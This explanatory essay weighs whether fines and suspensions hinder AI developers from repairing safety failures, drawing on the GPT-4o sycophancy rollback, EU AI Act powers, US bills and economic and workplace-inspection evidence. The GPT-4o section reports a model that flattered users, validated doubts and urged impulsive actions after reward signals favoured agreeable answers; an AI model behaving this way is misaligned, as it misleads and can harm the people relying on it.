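# Whether fines and licence suspensions leave AI developers less able to fix safety failures

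## Sanctions, licences and what it takes to fix a safety failure

A regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an AI model already in public use can fine the developer, order the model off the market, or order the developer to repair it. In each case, the developer will almost always have to make the repair, because it has the model, the training records and the people who understand them. A penalty that deprives the developer of money, staff or access may therefore delay the repair, but it may also be the only reason the developer addresses the fault. The debate over fines and licence suspensions is about which of these effects is larger, and when.

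Repair, or remediation, means finding the cause of a safety failure, stopping the harm, fixing the cause and checking that the fix holds. Remediation capacity is the money, skilled staff, computing power, management attention and time an organisation needs to do this, along with access to the model and to data on how people use it. Money can buy only some of the other resources, and not always quickly. A developer can often rent more computing power at short notice, but it cannot hire a replacement who remembers why the team weighted the training data as it did, or buy fresh usage data from a product that has no users.

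A safety failure can also have causes outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best, and traces risk to the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. On that view, fixing a failure at a frontier developer might mean retraining the model, but it might equally mean changing who can approve a launch.

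### One repair from start to finish

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company withdrew the update voluntarily, so the case shows how a developer responded to a safety failure without a sanction.

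OpenAI detected the problem only after it had released the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company's standard tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the model had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. Staff then spent two days monitoring early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Detection relied on data from a live product and on staff to review it over a weekend.

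Within hours, late on Sunday night, engineers made a stopgap change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday they began moving everyone back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that all free users were back on the old version and that paid users would follow (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*). The company needed engineers on call, servers and an intact earlier version to do this, but it did not need to know why the update had failed.

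Diagnosis took longer, and on 2 May OpenAI was still calling its explanation an early assessment. The explanation concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked like an improvement when tried separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs-up data had probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Diagnosing this kind of failure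 requires the researchers who built the training run, their records and, to test a suspicion properly, enough computing power to train variants with one change left out.

For a lasting fix, OpenAI planned to refine its training techniques and system prompts and to add guardrails for honesty, Neowin reported. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat personality or reliability problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and try some updates on volunteers first. Retraining takes staff and computing power. The procedural changes mostly take management attention, because someone senior has to accept delaying a release when a few testers are uneasy about it.

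Any corrected update must then be tested and redeployed. At OpenAI, it goes through the standard test sets, long sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of real users, then a release that staff monitor as they did the first one. Testing takes evaluators and time, and the trial again requires users.

This account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to appear quick and frank. The dates fit what Altman posted during the week, but the explanation of the cause is harder for an outsider to check. The harm had largely stopped within about five days of the first release, while OpenAI was still studying the cause after that. A suspension order can compel a developer to stop the harm quickly, but the slower work afterwards uses most of the capacity. GPT-4o was also an easy case in one respect, because OpenAI had a better earlier version to return to. A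 developer whose model has the same fault in every version doesn't have that option.

### The kinds of sanction

A fine is a sum paid to the state for a breach, either once or for each day the breach lasts. It also takes up some of management's time, but the product stays on sale. A suspension orders an organisation to stop offering a product or carrying on an activity until the regulator lifts the order, so the organisation loses revenue and users as well. A corrective action plan is a binding list of repairs with deadlines, which the regulator negotiates or imposes. Regulators can also soften sanctions. A stayed sanction is a fine or suspension that takes effect only if the organisation fails to meet set conditions. Forbearance means reducing, delaying or withholding a sanction the regulator could have used.

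Actual schemes combine fines and suspensions. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a powerful AI system after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill's maximum daily penalty rises tenfold for a company that defies an emergency order. The fine is meant to enforce the suspension.

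A corrective action plan differs from a voluntary commitment with deadlines because a regulator could punish a company for missing them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with President Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board-level compliance review by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A regulator imposing a corrective action plan might well ask for the same things.

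### Suspending a company that has no licence

The phrase "licence suspension" comes from fields where companies need the state's permission to operate and the state can later take it away. In California, for example, driverless-car operators need state permits to run on public roads. Most frontier AI developers hold no general licence to train or sell models, so suspending a developer usually means ordering it to withdraw a model, block a service in some territory or stop exports.

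The European Union has the most explicit version of this power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can take several steps before it reaches a ban. On its AI Act Service Desk, the Commission describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice". It can also send legally binding requests for information, and sent the first in late August. One set dealt with safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' briefings, reported that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with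 access that can extend to source code.

Article 93 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, that it mitigate a risk where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk across the Union, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to copies that customers already have. The two have much the same effect for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, but recall is far harder for one that customers have downloaded. A provider that does not comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

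Article 93 also allows the AI Office to open a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This resembles a corrective action plan used in place of a sanction. It will help only if the commitments address the real cause of the failure, which the provider may not yet know at that stage.

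American law has no equivalent, though practice has moved towards one. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government access to new frontier models and expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline, in what the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called a "standardless export letter". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps, together with the government's say over when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6 broadly, amount to licensing in practice. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which seldom agrees with that organisation about regulation, called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and thought it in some ways worse than a formal one,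 because companies can hardly dispute an unwritten process. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration had still not released its framework. This secrecy directly affects repair, because a developer that does not know the standard cannot tell when it has met it.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December 2026 (Targeted News Service), would legally require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as creating a full licensing regime under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with independent verification organisations assessing the models. It compares the bill with two other proposals: the FRONTIER Act, which has no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators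 inside the companies. None of the three is law. MONITOR's supporters will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but AP expects them to struggle, partly because Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry.

How much an approval rule slows repairs depends largely on how it treats the corrected version of a model already on sale. Under a House bill from Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would review covered models before their first release and again before deployment after any substantial modification, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Each review could take 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A change to the system prompt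 like the one OpenAI made on that Sunday night might not count as substantial. A retrained model probably would, so review could delay the lasting fix by up to two months while the stopgap stayed in place. The wait might be worth it, because the faulty GPT-4o update was itself meant as an improvement, and a month of outside testing might have caught what OpenAI's own tests missed.

### Ability, willingness and safety in the meantime

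People arguing about sanctions often treat three questions as one: whether the punished company can still fix the failure, whether it wants to, and whether the public is safer in the meantime. Some of the answers can favour a sanction while others count against it.

Suppose a regulator had only fined OpenAI on the day the GPT-4o update reached everyone. OpenAI would have been about as able to fix the model as before, and presumably more motivated, but people would have kept talking to the flattering model until OpenAI acted. Now suppose the regulator had instead ordered GPT-4o offline altogether. The flattery would have stopped at once, even if nobody ever found its cause. But OpenAI would have lost the user feedback that had exposed the fault, and everyone who relied on the service for something harmless would have lost access to it. A narrower order to withdraw only the update would have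 required roughly what OpenAI did anyway.

Reported harm may fall after a suspension only because the product is no longer available, so the fall does not show that the developer has fixed the failure. When a fined company is slow to make repairs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it lacks the means or the interest. The distinction matters because a company short of means needs relief, while one short of interest needs pressure. Whether a suspension keeps people safe in the meantime also depends on where the danger is. Broadband Breakfast reported that the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, began in an internal test and used a model OpenAI had not released. An order to withdraw a product from sale would not have prevented it.

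A sanction can make the punished company more willing to address safety failures (specific deterrence), and it can have the same effect on other companies that see it (general deterrence). Two weeks after the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress interprets this as OpenAI taking note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI said only that the government had asked for the limit. A sanction could in principle slow the repair at one developer and still prevent failures at several others.

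Some people argue that sanctions prolong the danger from a safety failure by leaving the developer less able to fix it. Others argue that sanctions lead to repairs, because companies put off safety work until neglecting it has consequences for them. A third view is that the result depends on what the sanction takes away, when it takes effect and what the developer must do to end it. Most of the measured evidence comes from hospitals, nursing homes and schools, because so few AI developers have faced a fine or suspension over a safety failure.

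## The case that sanctions weaken the ability to repair

In June 2022 John Edwards, then the UK's Information Commissioner, told public bodies that for the next two years he would fine them for data breaches only in the most serious cases. His office, the ICO, enforces data protection law against hospitals and councils as well as companies. Edwards explained in an open letter that a fine on a private firm hurts its shareholders or directors, but a fine on a public body comes "directly from the budget for the provision of services". The people whose data leaked may then get worse services, so in effect, he wrote, they "get punished twice".

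Edwards was mainly concerned with who ends up paying, but the budget that pays a fine also has to cover the staff and systems that would prevent another breach. He still planned to issue public reprimands and enforcement notices, and to publish the amount he would otherwise have fined. In return he expected senior leaders to put time and money into data protection, and he called the policy a trial that he would reconsider if they didn't. His argument applied only to the public sector, so it gives little direct support for sparing private AI developers from fines.

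American nursing homes, about 70% of which are run for profit, make a similar argument. In June 2024 LeadingAge (2024) and 11 other organisations wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the homes, to oppose a plan for additional fines. They said the fines would divert money from residents' care and leave fewer homes eligible to run the training programmes that help them find nurses. After CMS went ahead, Mark Parkinson, president of the American Health Care Association, the industry's main trade group, said in its *Statement on Skilled Nursing Facility Prospective Payment System FY 2025 Final Rule* that fines "divert critical resources away from necessary improvements" and could close homes "already on the financial brink".

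The nursing home industry has an obvious interest in arguing that fines leave homes less able to fix failures. Parkinson had asked Donald Trump for relief in December 2016, and looser federal guidelines on fines followed, according to KFF Health News' *Neglect Unchecked*. *Just a Slap on the Wrist?* (Schumacher, 2026) compared the penalties that homes received in 2023 with their revenue. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Patrick Schumacher on the Role Of Civil Monetary Penalties*, the penalties came to less than 0.5% of annual patient revenue for about 70% of the fined homes, while 225 homes had penalties above 2%, and 21 of those lost between 5% and 10%. Even a 0.5% penalty would take half the profit of a home with a 1% margin, so the argument is plausible for some homes and weak for most.

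The coalition also complained that CMS sometimes imposes a fine long after a home has corrected the problem, in one case 1,596 days later. That may well be unfair, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the argument, because a fine imposed after a repair cannot have prevented that repair. It may still leave less money for the next one.

### How a sanction could reduce capacity

Most simply, a firm that pays a fine has less left for wages, equipment and outside help, and it may postpone a repair if it cannot afford both. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, a law review article on punishing corporations, argued that firms tolerate waste and unprofitable activities in good years, then cut costs when money runs short. This answers an economist's possible objection that a fine is a sunk cost, so a repair worth making before the fine is still worth making afterwards. Even a firm with only profitable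 operations may have to cut staff if a fine takes its working capital and it can't borrow more. Safety work is presumably vulnerable to such cuts, because its benefits are hard to show in the accounts.

The same firm may also struggle to borrow. Coffee expected banks to hesitate before lending to a newly convicted company, since lawsuits and further investigations often follow. Credit can tighten even before a court imposes a fine. He noted reports that companies accused of price-fixing had struggled to borrow because of what they might owe, and the founder of one packaging company said it had settled to keep its lenders. Customers may also leave if they doubt that a supplier will last. A suspension forces them to switch to a competitor, and some will stay there.

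Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, took this financial risk seriously when it set a payment plan for its penalties against Thames Water, a heavily indebted utility. The plan required Thames to pay 20% of the total, or £24.5 million, by the end of September 2025. Thames can pay the rest after it has restructured its finances or come through a special form of insolvency, but by March 2030 at the latest. Ofwat's enforcement director said the plan took account of the company's efforts to raise new capital.

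A firm may lose skilled staff because it lays them off, because they fear it will, or because a suspension has stopped their work. Rules can also cause the loss directly, as when a fined nursing home loses its right to train nurses. An AI developer would find it especially hard to replace the people who built the faulty training run. A suspension order can also bar current employees from the model. The June 2026 export-control order against two Anthropic models barred access by any foreign national, which included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

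Legal defence can take up the time of the staff who remain. This argument rests on reasoning about how disputes go, and no measurements support it. Once a regulator opens a case, the company's lawyers need to understand what went wrong, and the people best able to explain it are often the engineers who would otherwise be fixing it. Managers prepare evidence and check public statements with counsel. Hiring more lawyers does little to help, since they all need time with the same few engineers.

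Sanctions may also discourage staff from recording faults. Repairs usually begin when somebody notices a problem and writes it down. If that note could later help a regulator prove a breach, staff may write it vaguely or mention the problem only in conversation, leaving the next team with less information.

Coffee described two cases of concealment inside companies. Ford engineers tampered with cars during official emissions tests, and the company eventually paid $7 million in penalties. At a chemical plant that dumped mercury into the Niagara River, the manager apparently feared that head office would close the ageing plant if it had to pay for new equipment. These cases show that employees hide problems under pressure, but the pressure came at least partly from their own companies. Coffee used them to argue that fining a company often fails to influence the middle managers who make the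 decisions.

How sanctions affect record-keeping depends on what the law rewards. The legal scholars Arlen and Kraakman described US lawmakers, particularly in criminal law, as moving away from strict corporate liability for agents' wrongdoing and towards rules that reduce or remove liability when a company acts to deter it. Without such relief, a company that searches thoroughly for its own faults may mainly produce evidence against itself.

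The last way that sanctions could weaken repair applies only to suspensions. A suspended product produces no new data from live use, the kind that exposed the flattery in GPT-4o. The developer could still search old records for the cause of a failure, but it could not watch ordinary users try the corrected version, and a rare fault might never appear in a small trial. The developer could not get the suspension lifted if the regulator first required proof from real use.

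### How one sanction could lead to another

These losses could make another failure more likely, which would bring another sanction and reduce capacity further. Researchers have described something like this in an American programme that cuts Medicare payments to hospitals when too many patients return within 30 days. They found that hospitals serving disadvantaged patients tended to receive larger penalties, and that frequent penalties limited some hospitals' ability to "invest in quality improvement activities", FierceHealthcare reported. The nursing-home trade group AHCA/NCAL made a similar complaint in *AHCANCAL Reacts to the Biden Administration’s Plan to Strengthen Oversight*, saying that escalating penalties had not turned around the industry's worst performers.

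Repeated penalties at the same institutions are consistent with a spiral, but they could have other causes. A hospital may keep missing its target because its patients are poorer and more likely to be readmitted, whatever it spends on improvement. A nursing home may keep breaking the rules because fines cost its owner less than nurses do. In a spiral, each sanction removes more capacity than the organisation can rebuild before the next one, and the loss outweighs any extra effort the sanction prompts. A company that can earn back a fine within a few weeks is unlikely to enter such a spiral.

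### Coffee's deterrence trap

Coffee's main concern was whether a fine could be large enough to deter a company at all. He considers a company that will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. Its expected loss is the fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch and convict it. If *G* is the gain and *p* is that chance, the fine has to be at least *G*/*p* to cancel out the gain. For a gain of $1 million, the fine has to be at least $4 million if the chance is 25%, and at least $12.5 million if it is 8%.

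Now suppose the company has only $10 million. It can't pay $12.5 million, and threatening it with $50 million wouldn't deter it any more, because it can't lose more than it has. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. A company with wealth *W* falls into it whenever *p* is below *G*/*W*, which is 10% in this example.

Payment by instalments only partly solves the problem. A delayed fine costs the company less in real terms unless the court adds interest, and lenders may refuse to lend the money. Coffee thought that safety offences were more likely to meet the conditions for the trap than price-fixing, the offence economists usually studied. Price-fixing involves several companies, any of which might expose it, whereas a single firm can hide a safety violation, and the users of a dangerous product may never learn of the hazard.

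If a court raises the fine anyway, other people bear part of the cost, an effect Coffee called overspill. Shareholders lose money first, then bondholders and other creditors. A company close to insolvency may lay off junior employees who gained nothing from the offence. A company with little competition may recover some of the fine by raising prices. This extends Edwards's worry about victims to the private sector, although customers of a firm with strong competitors have more protection than people who depend on a public service.

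Coffee believed that overspill helped to explain why judges imposed such low fines. In the 1950s conspiracy among American makers of electrical equipment, the average fine per company was $16,550. Fines this small barely reduce a large company's ability to fix failures, but they also do little to deter it. A fine high enough to deter a small company might take all the money it needs for repairs.

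He proposed other penalties, such as fines paid in company shares instead of cash, rather than leniency. He wanted prosecutors to pursue individual managers as well as the firm.

### Shavell's judgment-proof problem

A company can also be too poor to pay for the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay in full may take too few precautions, and may engage in dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. In his example, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose.

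Suppose a small firm has a 20% chance of causing $100,000 of harm and could reduce that chance to 10% with a precaution that takes effort worth $5,000. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. A firm with $60,000 in assets would take it, because its own expected loss falls by 10% of $60,000, or $6,000. A firm with $30,000 would save only $3,000, so it would skip the precaution.

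Shavell's model covers one possible accident, with no earlier fine. But if the firm with $60,000 paid a $30,000 fine for a previous failure, it would have the poorer firm's incentives when it faced the next risk. It could still take the precaution but would no longer find it worthwhile. On this account, a fine can contribute to the spiral by weakening a firm's motive for safety, even if the firm keeps the staff and skills it needs.

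The outcome depends on the liability rule. The example so far assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. The firm with $30,000 will then spend $5,000 on the precaution to avoid liability, because skipping it carries a 20% chance of losing everything, an expected loss of $6,000. Shavell proved more generally that some firms that would not take proper care under strict liability, because they have too few assets at stake, will take it under a negligence rule. A penalty that a firm can avoid by doing the safety work may therefore influence even a firm with little to lose.

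Lawmakers could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy liability insurance before they take on dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that asset requirements can exclude small firms whose work would be worthwhile, and that insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful if insurers cannot see what precautions a firm takes.

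### What would still apply to a rich company

Sanctions can hinder repairs by reducing a company's cash or worrying its lenders, but only if the company is short of money or close to it. A rich company can pay a fine and still fund the repair, and its lenders have little reason to worry unless they expect much larger claims.

Coffee's trap also requires a fine that approaches the company's total wealth. A legal limit may keep a large AI developer's fine far below that. The EU's limit is 3% of worldwide turnover, so by Coffee's formula a breach that gained the developer 1% of turnover would still be profitable unless the chance of punishment exceeded one in three. The fine might then fail to deter the developer but leave it fully able to make repairs.

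Shavell's judgment-proof problem can also affect richer companies because it depends on the size of the possible harm. If a frontier model contributed to a catastrophe, the damage could exceed any developer's assets. That possibility would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe, but it would not mean that an ordinary fine left the developer unable to repair a fault.

Wealth protects a company much less against the other ways sanctions can weaken repair. A rich company may spend longer in court because it can afford to. When American makers of cardboard containers faced price-fixing charges in 1978, most of the companies sued in the related civil cases settled, for an estimated $310 million in all. Two of the largest, the Continental Group and Mead, fought the criminal charges and won. Coffee suspected that only the biggest companies could afford such a fight. An AI developer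 with comparable resources might tie up its engineers for years in a case that a smaller one would settle quickly.

When a developer has plenty of money, the case is stronger against suspensions than against fines. A rich developer can avoid layoffs and raise salaries, but it cannot replace ordinary users while its product is offline, or give engineers access to a model if an order forbids it. Both sanctions also risk making employees less willing to write down incriminating faults, and money does not remove that risk.

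### Whether AI companies make this argument

No AI developer or industry body appears to have argued publicly that a fine or suspension would leave it less able to repair a safety failure. OpenAI could have done so in November 2026, when California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem found at every major laboratory. It also listed improvements it had already made, including stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the company promised to keep working with the attorney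 general and did not claim that penalties would hinder repairs.

Anthropic's complaint about the June export-control order comes closer. The company said the government had given no specific details of its concern, which would make a fault harder to fix. But its main objection, according to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), was that the government had overreacted to a narrow way of bypassing the models' safeguards. The company warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop almost all new releases. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, which represents leading AI companies, also objected to the process, telling Politico there was "a real need for a formal process" (The Next Web, 2026).

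The industry usually argues against regulation by pointing to the cost of compliance. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) records that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, on the grounds that it would burden developers and stifle innovation. OpenAI warned California's governor in 2025 against placing burdens meant for large companies on smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). This argument partly resembles the nursing homes' case, since money and staff used for compliance are not available for other work. But companies pay compliance costs whether or not anything has gone wrong, and some of that money funds the teams that would fix a failure.

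AI companies may avoid the stronger argument because it would require them to admit, including to potential investors, that a fine could leave them unable to fix their own models.

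## The case that sanctions bring repairs about

A developer that can afford to fix a fault may still decide not to. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated lawbreaking as this kind of choice. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. On this account, offenders can have the same motives as everyone else but stand to gain more or lose less by offending. The state can change that balance by altering the punishment or the chance of conviction.

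The same reasoning gives a condition for a firm that knows of a fault in its product. The firm will make the repair if

*C* < *p* × *F* + *L*

Here *C* is the cost of the repair, *p* is the chance that a regulator will discover the fault and punish the firm for not fixing it, and *F* is the fine. *L* is the other losses that the repair would avoid, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

Suppose a developer learns that its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. A repair would cost $20 million in staff time, computing power and a delayed launch. If the developer does nothing, it runs a 25% chance of a fine and expects to lose $5 million in other ways. With a fine of $40 million, doing nothing costs $15 million on average, so the developer skips the repair. With a fine of $80 million, doing nothing costs $25 million on average, so the repair is cheaper. The two options cost the same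 at a fine of $60 million. Coffee's formula gives the same figure if the gain is the $15 million saved by skipping the repair, which is the $20 million repair cost minus the $5 million in other losses.

This assumes that the repair removes the risk completely. If the repair only halved the chance of a fine and the other losses, the fine would have to exceed $140 million to make the repair worthwhile. That is a problem for AI regulators, because a developer may not know before it retrains a model whether the retraining will work.

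The regulator could also leave the fine at $40 million and double the chance of catching the fault. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In his model, this holds only for offenders who like taking risks. Those who dislike risk respond more to severity, and those who care only about the average outcome, like the developer in the example, respond equally to both.

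*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which bear the cost of any accidents. Larger fines for accidents increase the total amount of safety training that the provider and the firms do. The provider has a reason to invest even if it never pays a fine, because the firms will pay more for access to a safer model.

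Making accidents more expensive has diminishing returns, however. If doubling the safety data halves the accident rate, and the customers are doing the extra training, the cost of an accident must quadruple before the customers double the data. Fines also reduce profits in Tsoy's model, and very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes, and assumes perfect enforcement.

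### Finding the means for a repair

Much of a company's capacity to fix safety failures depends on how managers use the resources they have, though critics of sanctions tend to treat that capacity as a fixed stock that a fine depletes. A developer can move engineers off a new product, or give safety researchers some of the computing power it had reserved for its next model. Neither looks worthwhile while failures cost the company little. The threat of a fine can probably also get management's attention quickly, though it can't replace engineers who have left.

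Mendeloff and Gray (2005) described two accounts of how firms respond to safety inspections. In the traditional economic account, a firm already makes the best use of its resources, so an inspection affects what it does only if it changes the costs and benefits of compliance. In the behavioural account, firms deal with problems one at a time, and an inspection leads them to deal with safety sooner.

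Evidence from Pennsylvania manufacturers fits the behavioural account fairly well. *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2010) studied visits by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator. Inspections that ended in penalties reduced both the kinds of injury that OSHA's standards address and other kinds. The researchers concluded that some managers had gone beyond what the standards required. A firm that could only just afford to correct its violations would probably not have gone further.

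A one-off fine that a developer has already paid is a sunk cost, so it should not affect the next decision. Suppose the developer in the example ignored its first fault, paid $80 million and then found a second fault with the same costs and risks. A repair would still cost $20 million and doing nothing would still cost $25 million on average, so the developer would save $5 million on average by making the repair. The earlier fine may even strengthen its motive to make repairs, if managers now think the regulator is more likely to punish them again.

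The argument holds only if the developer can raise the $20 million, so it doesn't apply to firms that the first fine has left short of cash. It also doesn't apply to suspensions or daily penalties, which keep costing the developer money until it makes the repair and so can give it a reason to finish sooner. If a suspension costs a developer $2 million a day in lost profit, it is worth spending up to $20 million to finish the repair ten days earlier.

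### What happened at inspected workplaces

Workplace safety provides unusually good evidence on enforcement, because regulators have sometimes chosen whom to inspect by lottery. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which could make safety appear to get worse.

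In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The team found no clear sign that inspections had weakened the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no detectable harm to credit ratings, employment, payroll or sales. But the data were compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall in sales to an 8.8% rise, so the study could have missed a moderate loss.

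Levine called the design a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. Reviewers at the US Department of Labor disagreed and rated the causal evidence moderate. The researchers didn't know which firms had entered Cal/OSHA's lottery and lost, so they had to choose a comparison group themselves. The reviewers still thought inspections had caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

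The same researchers later studied a federal lottery for safety inspections that covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, and this time they knew which workplaces had not been chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3%, or about 4% for the workplaces inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

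Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery, which would have made the effect look smaller. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger effect, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9% over five years. They calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections were likely to help most.

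These experiments tested the effect of inspections, whether or not a fine followed. *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012) compared inspections with and without penalties at single-site manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19–24% a year over the following two years, while inspections without penalties had no such effect. A systematic review of studies from 1990 to 2013 by the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research body, found strong evidence that inspections with citations or penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that those without penalties do not.

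However, inspectors penalise firms where they find violations, and those firms may have more room to improve than others. Injuries also tend to fall on their own after an unusually bad year, as Levine pointed out, so an inspection prompted by a bad year can look more effective than it was. The studies are therefore better evidence that enforcement as a whole works than that fines themselves do.

The effect has also varied over time. *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) estimated that an inspection with a penalty cut injuries by 19% in 1979–85 and 11% in 1987–91, but by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. Gray and Mendeloff couldn't fully explain the decline. The later Pennsylvania figures suggest a recovery, at least in that state.

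Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections*, combined 12 studies from Europe and North America and found a 25% lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a plausible range of 3% to 43%. Individual results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular scheme. Several of the studies reviewed found that penalties improved safety only when they were high. In another, inspections and advisory visits were associated with fewer deaths, but higher average penalties were not.

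Firm size is a more serious complication for AI developers. Haviland and colleagues found no effect at workplaces with more than 250 employees, and the leading AI developers are much bigger than that. Perhaps large manufacturers already had safety departments, or perhaps the fines were too small for senior managers to notice. The first explanation would mean that fines add little at a well-run developer, while the second would be a reason to make them larger. Schubert and colleagues cite a contrary study, in which repeat violations became less common after inspections at large companies and more common at small ones.

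### The effect on other companies

A fine that weakens one firm may still make an industry safer if it leads competitors to take more care. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, tested for this effect at 217 American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so the researchers could track compliance at both fined mills and their neighbours.

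One additional fine on a mill reduced the violation rate across its state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attributed this to the regulator's reputation, because managers were unsure how strict it would be and took a fine on a neighbour as a sign that they might be next. Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the wider research on pollution and found that enforcement substantially reduced violations at both targeted firms and others, and that emissions fell too.

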